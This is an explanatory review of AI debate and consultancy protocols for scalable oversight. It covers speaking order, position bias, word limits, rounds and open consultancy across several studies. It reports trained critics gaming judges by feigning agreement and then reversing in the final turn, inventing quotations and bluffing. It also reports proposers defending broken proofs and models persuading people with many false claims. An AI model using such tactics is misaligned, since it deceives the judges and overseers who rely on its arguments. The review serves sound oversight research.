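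Having the last word may not fully explain the second speaker's advantage. Before each debate, the first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with the model's own view. It often switched sides to suit that judge, but the actual judge was not told to hold those views. The second speaker was therefore probably left with the side that models tend to believe, and the study found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. The judge also picked the same side in about 86% of the sequential debates on a given question, whichever models were debating. Since the questions had no agreed answers, the study could not show whether speaking order caused judges to make mistakes. Still, Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns in their 2026 study because of the second speaker's advantage, and this seems a sensible precaution.

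Judge models can also be biased towards whichever answer is listed first or second, even if neither debater had an extra chance to reply. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported this position bias in 2024 and recommended judging every question twice, with the order reversed. If a judge picks the second answer both times, the two verdicts favour different debaters and cancel out. This doubles the number of judgements. Software can swap the two statements in a simultaneous round, but in a sequential debate the replies would then come before the statements they answer, so researchers have to run a new debate with the other side opening.

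Kenton and colleagues also found that judges often had a position bias, which was stronger in debate than in their other protocols. But using both orders did not significantly change average accuracy and only slightly reduced its variance, so they concluded that randomising the order was enough. Using both orders was more important for Khan and colleagues because, when they used only one, the correct answer always came first, and a judge that favoured first answers would have looked more accurate than it was. Randomising the order solves that problem for an average over many debates, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts, which are used as rewards in training.

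### Training a critic that speaks last

Models not trained to debate may make little use of a final turn. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three model pairings where debate helped the judge. They warn that this result doesn't show what would happen under training, which gives a critic thousands of chances to discover what works in the last turn.

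Wells and colleagues trained models this way in 2026. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, played both proposer and critic on the harder problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, or in some runs the Qwen model itself. The two-turn version had a solution and a critique. The four-turn version added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the critic. For comparison, the researchers also trained a proposer without a critic, using the judge's verdicts as the reward in one case and the known correct answers in another.

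The proposer's accuracy on problems held back from training rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate versions did better than training on verdicts without a critic, but worse than training on the correct answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart. That judge could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

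Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they contained a mistake. In the four-turn version, it learned to say first that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The Llama judge's accuracy in the four-turn run fell steeply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge showed the same trend, but it was slower and milder.

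Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic gains only when the judge rejects a solution and speaks last in both versions. The critic's sudden reversals are good evidence that the last turn matters, because agreeing at first leaves the proposer with nothing to rebut. But the proposer didn't speak last in any run, and the published curves come from a single random seed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speaking last from that of the critic's reward. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the starting model had largely mastered these problems. They think this led the researchers to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments).

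The 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues include the missing comparison. With their standard judge, letting the critic speak last did not ruin the verdicts as long as its critiques were short, and adding a closing rebuttal showed no benefit in preliminary runs. They then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a rebuttal, the critic now easily swayed the judge by bluffing. It invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem.

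Adding a closing rebuttal kept the weakened judge's verdicts closer to the truth and brought proposer accuracy nearly up to the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals fell short of honest argument, since the proposer learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, they helped when the judge was least able to check a critique unaided, which is the situation debate is meant for.

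### Sharing the last word

As one remedy, Wells and colleagues suggest ending the debate with simultaneous final statements. The proposer and critic would exchange arguments as before, and then each would write a final statement without seeing the other's. The critic could no longer wait for the proposer to finish before changing its position.

The drawback of simultaneous final statements is that each side can make a new claim that goes unanswered. In the counting example, the critic could close by saying that the question meant numbers divisible by 2 or 5 but not both, which would make the answer 50. The proposer, writing at the same time, could rebut this only by predicting it. Both sides can use this tactic, but a dishonest debater gains much more from it than an honest one, which gains little because its claims should survive a reply anyway.

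*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) recommends looking at how American policy debate handles the problem. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in the rebuttal speeches, and judges know to ignore any that appear. The speaking order also reverses before the rebuttals, so that the affirmative side, which has to prove its case, speaks both first and last. However, in the high-school version, its first rebuttal has only five minutes to answer 13 minutes of opposing speeches.

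Ethan Elasky, commenting on the post, warned that simultaneous turns alone could still encourage both sides to save arguments for the end. Elasky suggested that each side set out its full case at the start and afterwards respond only to something new, and only directly. Under this rule, the critic in the counting example could not bring up the meaning of "or" in its closing statement, because it could have done so in its first critique. But the judge has to enforce the rule, and a judge who barely follows the subject may not be able to tell a late argument from a legitimate response. Elasky also mentioned Barnes and Christiano's proposal to let debaters give up a little reward for an extra round, which an honest debater could use to answer a late falsehood.

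### A model of debate with two arguments

Economists had compared turn schedules long before AI debate. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein asked which schedule leads a listener to the fewest mistakes when there isn't time to hear everything.

Glazer and Rubinstein's model fits a variant of the hospital case. Suppose five hospitals have tried the triage rule, and a manager wants to know whether waits fell at most of them. Two debaters know all five results. One always wants the manager to conclude "yes" and the other "no". Each can cite only results that support its own side, and neither can lie. The manager has time to hear two results and decides in advance which verdict each combination will lead to. There are 32 possible sets of results, and Glazer and Rubinstein found how many the best rule gets wrong under each schedule.

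| Schedule | Fewest mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater cites two hospitals | 4 |
| Each debater cites one, simultaneously | 5 |
| One debater cites a hospital, then the other replies | 3 |

The best simultaneous rule described arranges the hospitals in a circle, and "no" wins only by citing a neighbour of the hospital that "yes" cites. Each side has an even chance of winning in ten of the 32 cases, so the rule makes five mistakes on average. Simultaneous debate therefore does worse than listening to one debater.

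The sequential rule is stranger. The "yes" debater speaks first, and the "no" debater wins only with a particular reply:

| "Yes" cites hospital | "No" wins by citing hospital |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If waits fell at hospitals 1, 2 and 4, the "yes" debater cites hospital 1. The "no" debater can't cite hospital 2 because waits fell there too, so "yes" wins, which is correct. The rule gives the wrong verdict only if waits fell at just 1 and 2, at just 3 and 4, or at 1, 3 and 5.

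Replies help here because a debater's choice of reply reveals information. If the "no" debater answers hospital 1 with hospital 3, the manager can infer that waits fell at hospital 2 as well. With simultaneous turns, neither debater knows which result it has to answer, so the manager can't make that inference. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) studies the choice of a winning rule in a probabilistic setting, where the true state determines what each side can say. In Heckett's example, an economist with many historical cases has more flexibility in answering a politician than an economist with few.

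Some of Glazer and Rubinstein's assumptions carry over to AI debate. The debaters know more than the judge, want opposite verdicts and choose their statements strategically, and the judge can take in only part of the evidence. The assumption that every piece of evidence has equal weight carries over less well, since in the original hospital debate one comparison with last summer outweighed everything else. An even bigger difference is the ban on lying, which makes the model closer to a debate over checked evidence than to a free-text debate, where the main purpose of a reply is to expose a lie.

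The advantage of sequential turns also depends on the judge following an odd table exactly. If the manager instead sorts the hospitals into a group of two and a group of three, and requires a reply from the same group, the rule is much easier to state but leads to seven mistakes, more than with the best rule for a single speaker.

Glazer and Rubinstein mention another procedure that makes no mistakes, and it closely resembles a proposal followed by a critique. The "yes" debater names three hospitals where it claims waits fell, and the "no" debater wins only by proving that the claim is false for one of them. The list therefore survives exactly when it is true, although the manager sees proof about one hospital at most. The "no" debater speaks last, which does no harm because it can't fake the proof. The critics that Wells and colleagues trained could invent a flaw, so a true list could lose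 to such a critic.

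## Number of rounds and length limits

More room to write lets a critic who can invent flaws do more damage, but the proposer also needs room to answer. A protocol limits both through the number of rounds, the words per turn and the total length of the transcript. With two debaters, the total is twice the number of rounds multiplied by the words per turn, so changing one of these figures changes at least one other. Going from one round of 150-word turns to three gives each debater two chances to reply, but it also raises the judge's reading from 300 words to 900. If the verdicts improve, the cause could be the replies or the extra material.

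### A budget of 900 words

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave debate and consultancy the same total word limit. Language models argued over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Both formats had three rounds. Each of the two debaters could write up to 150 words per turn and the lone consultant up to 300, for a maximum of 900 words in either format. With the same limit per turn, a debate judge could have read twice as much about the story as a consultancy judge, and debate might have looked better for that reason alone.

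The budget also limited verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to favour longer arguments even when they are worse. In early experiments, Khan and colleagues had debaters revise their arguments after feedback from a critic model. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether better content or greater length had made the difference. They then ran a tournament in which two models wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, clearly preferred the longer ones. Some of that preference may have been reasonable, since a 300-word argument can hold more evidence than a 100-word one.

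The models were poor at hitting a word count, and Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt asked for. To enforce the limit, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words, generated three candidates for every argument they needed, and discarded any below 70 words or above 150. If too few remained, they truncated the long ones. A typical debate was probably closer to 600 words than 900.

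Later experimenters copied some of these limits. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave debaters and consultants the same 150 words per turn. In 2026, Carro and colleagues chose 100 words to hold human judges' attention.

| | Rounds | Words per turn | Most the AI side can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 3 | 150 | 900 |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 3 | 300 | 900 |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), debate | 3 | 150 | 900 |
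| Kenton and colleagues (2024), consultancy | 3 | 150 | 450 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 3 | 100 | 600 |

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all their tasks, but their debate judges could read twice as much argument as their consultancy judges. The extra argument may explain some of the difference.

### More rounds for an untrained debater

Khan and colleagues also ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, and AI judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, while weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds, because a debater needs the second to criticise and the third to defend. They also wanted human judges to have two chances to ask questions, since Michael and colleagues had found that people tend to end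 debates too early.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the rounds go on. But when GPT-4-Turbo, a strong judge, rated individual arguments in their study, it found the dishonest debater's arguments less convincing in later rounds. A simpler explanation is that weak judges lose track of a long transcript. The honest debaters also wasted some of their extra turns repeating evidence.

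Consultancy did improve with more rounds. The judge asks the consultant a question in each round, and consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive as the questions continued.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues instead cut the number of rounds from three to one and found no significant effect on judge accuracy in either debate or consultancy. Debaters cannot rebut each other in a single simultaneous round, so if judges do as well with one round, they are mostly comparing two opening statements. Kenton and colleagues called the result a mildly negative sign for debate, but thought that training might teach debaters to make better use of later rounds.

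*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a similar plateau in debates among copies of a small model that evaluate the safety of other models' outputs. Agreement with the reference labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.57 without debate to 0.70 with one round and 0.73 with three, then fell to 0.72 with five, a drop small enough to be noise. Most of the benefit came from the first round, and three rounds cost over three times as much as no debate.

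None of these tests separates the effect of more replies from the effect of more text. Comparing three rounds of 150 words with one round of 450 would do so, but neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues reports such a comparison. The tests also used AI judges. The best clue about human judges is Khan and colleagues' analysis of the debates they got wrong. In 26% of these debates, the honest debater had not properly answered the opponent, which another round might have fixed. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence, which another round could easily have made worse.

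### Google DeepMind's training study

None of these debater models had been trained to win. When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters, in a study Google DeepMind published in August 2026, a length limit proved essential.

The debaters were copies of one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, which learned to play both proposer and critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. The debater model started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it. The researchers set aside half of the problems for testing.

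They compared these ways of training the proposer:

| Training | Turns | Reward comes from | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | Solution | Judge | 72.6% |
| Debate | Solution, critique | Judge | 74.7% |
| Debate with rebuttal | Solution, critique, rebuttal | Judge | No advantage over debate in preliminary runs |
| True answers | Solution | Answer checker | 77.3% |

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit, but the critique shown to the judge was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Longer critiques received a penalty that grew with the excess. The proposer's solution had no word limit.

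In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in their summary that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. That makes sense, because if the judge rejects nearly everything, a correct solution earns no more than a wrong one and the proposer has nothing to learn from. Kenton and colleagues think the critic has a built-in advantage. It can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

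The protocol doesn't require the critic to be honest. Only the proposer's first answer matters after training, so the paper discards the rest of the debate and compares the critic to a motivated defence attorney. Its concern was the quality of the advocacy. Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

Peak accuracy with debate was only about two percentage points higher than without a critic, which closes about 45% of the gap to training on true answers. The more useful result is that accuracy with a critic then levelled off near its peak instead of falling, so a developer would not need to know when to stop training.

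The two-point difference is somewhat uncertain, partly because it comes from few runs. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and had only one run with true answers. They calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

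The study also provides little evidence about which limit is best. Each limit had only one or two runs, and the researchers pooled them because their accuracy and training curves looked alike. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes won too often, though the proposer's accuracy held up. The length at which critiques overwhelm this judge is therefore above 150 words, and would probably differ for another judge.

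Instructions did not work as a substitute for a limit. One prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded, because conceding earned no reward. Training also overrode an instruction telling the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as that of a proposer with ordinary instructions, because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

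The evidence favours short critiques but not short solutions. In a version without a critic, Kenton and colleagues asked the proposer for solutions in numbered steps and capped the characters in each step, hoping that small steps would be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version and then fell quickly. They suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

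Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that some errors can't be explained within the 150-word limit. Explaining also proved hard in a separate experiment. They trained a critic on the true answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too erratic or too hard to persuade, and did not report whether longer critiques would have helped.

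### An extra turn for a weaker judge

An extra turn can partly make up for a judge's weakness, as the closing rebuttal did in Kenton and colleagues' study. With the judge's step-by-step reasoning turned off, training did worst without a critic, better with a critique, and best with both a critique and a rebuttal.

The weakened judge was less reliable at the start, but with a rebuttal in the transcript, its verdicts got worse no faster than the stronger judge's had without one. Kenton and colleagues conclude that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. Training with a mediocre judge is slow but useful if the judge gets no worse, while even a good judge eventually trains debaters to fool it if they learn how.

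The judges probably differed because the stronger one could work through the problem on its own and use the debate as a set of hints. The weakened one had to rely on what the debaters wrote, so it benefited more from corrections in the transcript.

### Selecting solutions instead of training

In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment studied extra turns using best-of-N selection, which keeps the attempts that the judge scores highest. Like training, this favours what the judge prefers, but it takes fewer resources and leaves the model unchanged.

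With a critic and a rebuttal, the selection has several layers:

1. The proposer writes many solutions to a question, the critic writes many critiques of each, and the proposer writes several rebuttals to each critique.
2. The judge reads each combination and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" is the score.
3. The researchers calculate how each solution would score if the critic picked the most damaging of several critiques and the proposer picked the best of several rebuttals.
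4. They calculate how often the solution with the highest resulting score is actually correct.

Arcadia Alignment considers success on this test necessary but not sufficient for training to work. Selection happens separately for each question, so it can't reveal a trick that a model would learn on some questions and then use on all of them, such as impersonating the judge.

The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet usually got wrong.

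On the programming problems and the puzzles, adding a critique made the selected solutions more accurate, and adding a rebuttal improved them again. Each extra turn also adds text from a strong model, so debate was compared with a proposer that had no critic but enough extra thinking to match the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

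The rebuttal also backfired on Lean. The proposer won more often but was correct less often, so the judge must have been accepting defences of broken proofs. Whether a Lean proof works can depend on a lemma's exact name or a command's exact behaviour. The instructions forbade the proposer to concede, and a judge that can't look these things up can't easily reject a confident claim that a lemma exists.

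One of the programming problems shows how short a good critique can be. It concerns a random walk on a star-shaped network, and the proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of moves needed to visit every point. In the simplest case that exposes the error, the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row. The first move reaches one end, and reaching the other takes four more moves on average, so the correct answer is 5, but the formula gives 6.

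A weak critique miscalculated this case as 6 and said that the formula matched. The judge then gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. With a stronger critique that used the same case as a counterexample, the judge's estimate fell to zero. Both critiques ran to over 200 words, but the decisive point fits in fewer than 20. The stronger critique also contained an arithmetic error, because it wrongly gave the average as 4. The judge missed this error but still reached the right verdict, which is enough for rewarding the proposer, though the missed error is a reason for some concern about the judge.

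Using the most damaging critique or the best rebuttal instead of an ordinary one made almost no overall difference. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped much more. Several short, independent critiques may therefore be a better use of a word budget than one long exchange. An AI judge can easily read them separately, but a human judge would have to read them all.

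### Why rebuttals can help training and not verdicts

These gains seem to conflict with other findings. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that later rounds did not help judges, and Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that rebuttals did not help them either, though they left open how rebuttals affect training.

Adding a rebuttal can affect judge accuracy and proposer accuracy differently. Suppose a proposer makes 20 attempts at a problem and only one is correct. The critic attacks all 20 and the judge rejects them all, so the judge is right 95% of the time. If a rebuttal then persuades the judge to accept the correct attempt, judge accuracy rises by just five points. But anyone choosing the judge's preferred attempt goes from picking at random among 20 rejects, with a 5% chance of being right, to picking the correct one every time. In training, the correct attempt would likewise go from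 receiving no reward to receiving all of it.

This can't be the full explanation, because Elasky and colleagues scored correct and incorrect solutions separately, and those scores would have clearly shown such a change. Their critic could also agree with the proposer, and a critic that endorses correct solutions makes few false accusations that need a rebuttal. Arcadia Alignment told its critic not to concede, and Google DeepMind's rewards had much the same effect, so correct solutions needed defending far more often.

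The judge's ability probably matters too. In the DeepMind study, the rebuttal helped only after the researchers had weakened the judge, and Arcadia Alignment's judge normally answered with a single word. But when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason before answering on the programming problems, the conclusions hardly changed. At most, these results support the rule that a rebuttal is worth its length when the critic attacks everything and the judge can't easily tell which attacks are sound.

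### Persuasion by volume

The risk of long turns applies to human judges too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change volunteers' minds about British policy questions in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI shifted opinions about six points further than these debaters did on a 100-point scale.

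The human debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After coaching, the gap between these debaters and the AI was about four points. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and message length, the estimated gap was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points either way.

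Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it could make. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

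These volunteers had no second AI to point out the false claims, and the questions were about opinions, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. It also varied speed and length together. Speed would hardly matter to a judge reading a finished transcript, but the number of claims would, because someone has to answer them.

A word limit reduces the number of claims by less than it reduces the number of words. The restricted AI wrote over 80% fewer words per conversation but made only about two-thirds fewer claims. Making a false claim also usually takes fewer words than refuting it. In the hospital debate, the claim "last summer's figure left out the longest waits" takes eight words. A proper reply might take 22: "According to the hospital's own note, it counted every wait last summer, including those over four hours, exactly as it does now."

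At these lengths, an opponent with 150 words can make 18 such claims, and an honest debater with 150 words can answer six of them. With a 50-word limit, the opponent can make six and the honest debater can answer two. The shorter limit leaves the judge with four unanswered claims instead of 12, but two-thirds go unanswered either way, so the contest is no fairer. Adding rounds with the same limit for both sides doesn't make it fairer either.

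Very short turns also keep honest debaters from being as precise as they need to be. In 2020, OpenAI allowed only 250 characters, about 40 words, and the honest debater could not pin down what "the iceberg" meant. A critic with 50 words can state a counterexample but may not be able to explain why a subtle step in a proof fails.

Limiting the number of claims might work better than limiting words alone. Kenton and colleagues asked their critic for a single error that changes the final answer, and Arcadia Alignment asked its critic for one to three flaws. If the hospital manager allowed each side one claim per turn and 150 words to support it, the opponent would have to use its turn on the claim about last summer's figure, and the honest debater would have plenty of space to answer it.

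## Assigned positions and self-chosen answers

In the hospital debate, the opponent argued for "yes" because the rules required it to, whatever it believed about the triage rule. In many debate experiments, the experimenter likewise takes a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and gives each debater an assigned position, which is an answer to defend.

Assigning positions guarantees a disagreement, whereas two capable debaters who could choose freely would often agree. Irving and colleagues hoped that trained debaters would both tell the truth and so agree, and they stressed that their game forces nobody to lie. In their own experiments, though, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. People who can choose may tell the truth simply because they prefer to, and the experiment would then not show whether lying helps a player win.

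Assigning positions also means that each debater defends the correct answer half the time, so a judge who guesses scores 50%. A higher score has to come from the arguments or from what the judge already knew.

One drawback of assigning positions is that a model may defend a falsehood badly. Developers train most models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues warned in 2024 that this may handicap the dishonest debater. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, which supports this concern. Beating a weak dishonest opponent is an easy test for an honest debater, and a model trained to win would presumably lie better.

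### A consultant who has to lie half the time

The other drawback concerns the comparison with consultancy. Suppose a model knows the correct answer to 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. When the model acts as a consultant, the judge accepts correct answers 90% of the time and wrong answers 60% of the time. When two copies of the model debate, the judge picks the correct answer 78% of the time.

| Procedure | Who picks the consultant's answer | Final answers that are correct |
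|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | A coin toss | (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65% |
| Debate | No consultant | 78% |
| Open consultancy | The model | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% |
| Accepting the model's answer unheard | The model | 90% |

Debate beats assigned consultancy by 13 points and loses to open consultancy by seven, with the same model and judge in all three. The coin toss gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend on 50 questions, while the consultant would have chosen the wrong answer on only ten. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their assigned consultancy was probably a weak baseline for this reason.

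Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) argued against using assigned consultancy as a baseline. In a discussion of the post, a researcher who had used that baseline defended it. If a model is right 90% of the time, the researcher argued, a judge can score 90% by accepting every answer, without supervising the model. Starting from even odds makes it much easier to see how much useful information the judge gets from each method. The researcher added that nobody meant assigned consultancy for practical use, and that a fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

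### The case for open consultancy

AI safety researcher Fabien Roger wanted a way to get correct answers from a model that might be trying to mislead its supervisors. Letting such a model choose its own answer sounds reckless. His procedure is as follows:

1. The model picks an answer and writes a justification.
2. The judge reads both and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.
3. The model receives that probability as its reward.
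4. After training, the supervisors take whatever answer the model picks, without consulting the judge.

The argument for letting the model choose its answer is that if the best case for the true answer is more convincing than the best case for the false one, a model trained to convince will do better by choosing the truth, whatever its preferences. In the example above, a correct answer convinces the judge 90% of the time and a wrong one 60%, so the trained model should give the correct answer to all 90 questions it knows. If the two cases are equally convincing, a model that wants to mislead can pick the false answer every time, while assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the two cases were equally convincing should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

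Open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the judge scores how convincing each argument is. True arguments average 0.1 and false ones −0.1, but each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. In a debate, a judge who compares one argument from each side will prefer the true one only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, a consultant who can't predict the random variation does best by always arguing for the true answer, because true arguments score higher on average.

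A consultant can also work out the answer before committing to it. If only a long calculation can show whether a mathematical statement is true, a debater with an assigned position may find that the calculation supports the other side.

A commenter on Roger's post objected that the argument assumes truth is more convincing than falsehood, which may be so only when an opponent is there to attack the lie, as in debate. A layperson who read only one side might find a proof that the square root of 3 is rational just as convincing as a proof that it is irrational. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, but thought that only experiments could show when the difference starts to matter. He also changed his claim that open consultancy is "always" better than assigned consultancy to "usually".

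The condition without a critic in Google DeepMind's 2026 training study was close to the experiment he wanted, because the model chose its own answer and was rewarded for the judge's approval. Its accuracy eventually fell, so for that model and judge, the most convincing answer came to be wrong often enough that training did harm.

### Committing to an answer, and open debate

Under precommitment, debaters choose their own answers but must state them before arguing. In Irving and colleagues' image experiment, two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to the judge, a small classifier that saw only those few pixels. Without precommitment, the liar won if the judge named any wrong digit, so it could begin by making a 4 look like a 9 and switch to another digit when that failed. With precommitment, the liar could still choose the best of the nine wrong digits, but it had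 to name that digit at the start. In games with four pixels, precommitment raised the honest player's win rate from 59.7% to 85.2%.

The experimenters still decided who would lie, so the result more strongly supports holding debaters to their answers than letting both choose them. Debaters who both choose their answers may also have little reason to engage with each other. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports abandoning a format with two proposers early on. The judge scored each proposer on the quality of its own final answer, so neither had a reason to respond to the other.

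In the open debate that Kenton and colleagues introduced in 2024, the protagonist defends the answer it chooses, and the antagonist has to defend the other. The researchers reused existing debates. They asked the model each question directly, then labelled as protagonist whichever debater had been assigned the answer the model gave. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own.

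The protagonist's answer was correct on 88% of the questions about a text the judge couldn't see, 84% of the text-only questions without a hidden source, and 71% of the questions with images. Judges agreed with a consultant at least as often as with a protagonist on every kind of task. They did slightly better with consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, but much better with debate when it had chosen wrongly, because the opposing debater was arguing for the correct answer.

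Since the model was usually right, this trade-off did not favour debate overall. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the others, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues had looked for bugs after questions from Roger, and their correction in July 2024 raised open consultancy's accuracy.

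For training, though, judge accuracy matters less than the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. In the numerical example, a consultant wins 90% of the time when right and 60% when wrong, a difference of 30 points. A protagonist in a debate wins 78% of the time when right and 22% when wrong, a difference of 56 points. Debate therefore gives the model a much stronger incentive to answer correctly, even though the debate judge makes more mistakes.

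The protagonists in the experiment had no such reward. They defended the answer the model believed, which may differ from the one it would choose after training to win. Kenton and colleagues left fully open debate for future work. In that version, both sides choose their answers and may agree.

### A critic who may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues partly replaced assigned positions with self-chosen ones. The proposer writes its own solution, and the critic reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the same proposer defends the same solution alone, so neither condition forces a model to argue for something it believes is false.

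Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater model with a weaker judge. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judges could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, unlike the judges in reading-comprehension debates.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which is high only when a judge recognises both correct and incorrect solutions. Let a be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, b the number of incorrect ones it rejects, and e the number of mistaken verdicts. The F1 score is 2a / (2a + e) for correct solutions and 2b / (2b + e) for incorrect ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 scores are 0.75 and 0, so its macro-F1 is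 0.375.

| Debater and judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.761 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.752 |

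Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings. It made no detectable difference in the other two, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points there. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the first three pairings, they accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected correct ones about equally often with both.

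Scores were about the same without the rebuttals, so one critique is as good as a longer debate for checking a finished answer, and it takes less compute. Running two independent consultants on the code problems did not close the gap, which suggests that the critic helped by disagreeing and not just by adding text.

Two conditions separated the successful pairings from the others:

- The critic was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge was after reading the solution alone.
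- The judge checked the critic's claims, for example by tracing an input through the program, instead of just summarising them.

The share of correct verdicts backed by the judge's own checking fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate in the gpt-oss pairing, and from 67% to 53% in the smaller Qwen pairing. It stayed between 88% and 100% in the successful pairings.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the results can't show whether either matters without the other. Even a careful judge gains little from a critic no better than itself. Some separate evidence supports the first condition. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about three,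 because the new judge could evaluate solutions better by itself. A simpler prompt for the original judge also halved the lead, to about seven points.

The evidence that judges check the critic is weaker. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, as it would be if the judge copied the critic. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues reported that the 35-billion-parameter judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because critics make more mistakes on hard questions, but the researchers suspect that judges often accept the critic's opinion without checking it.

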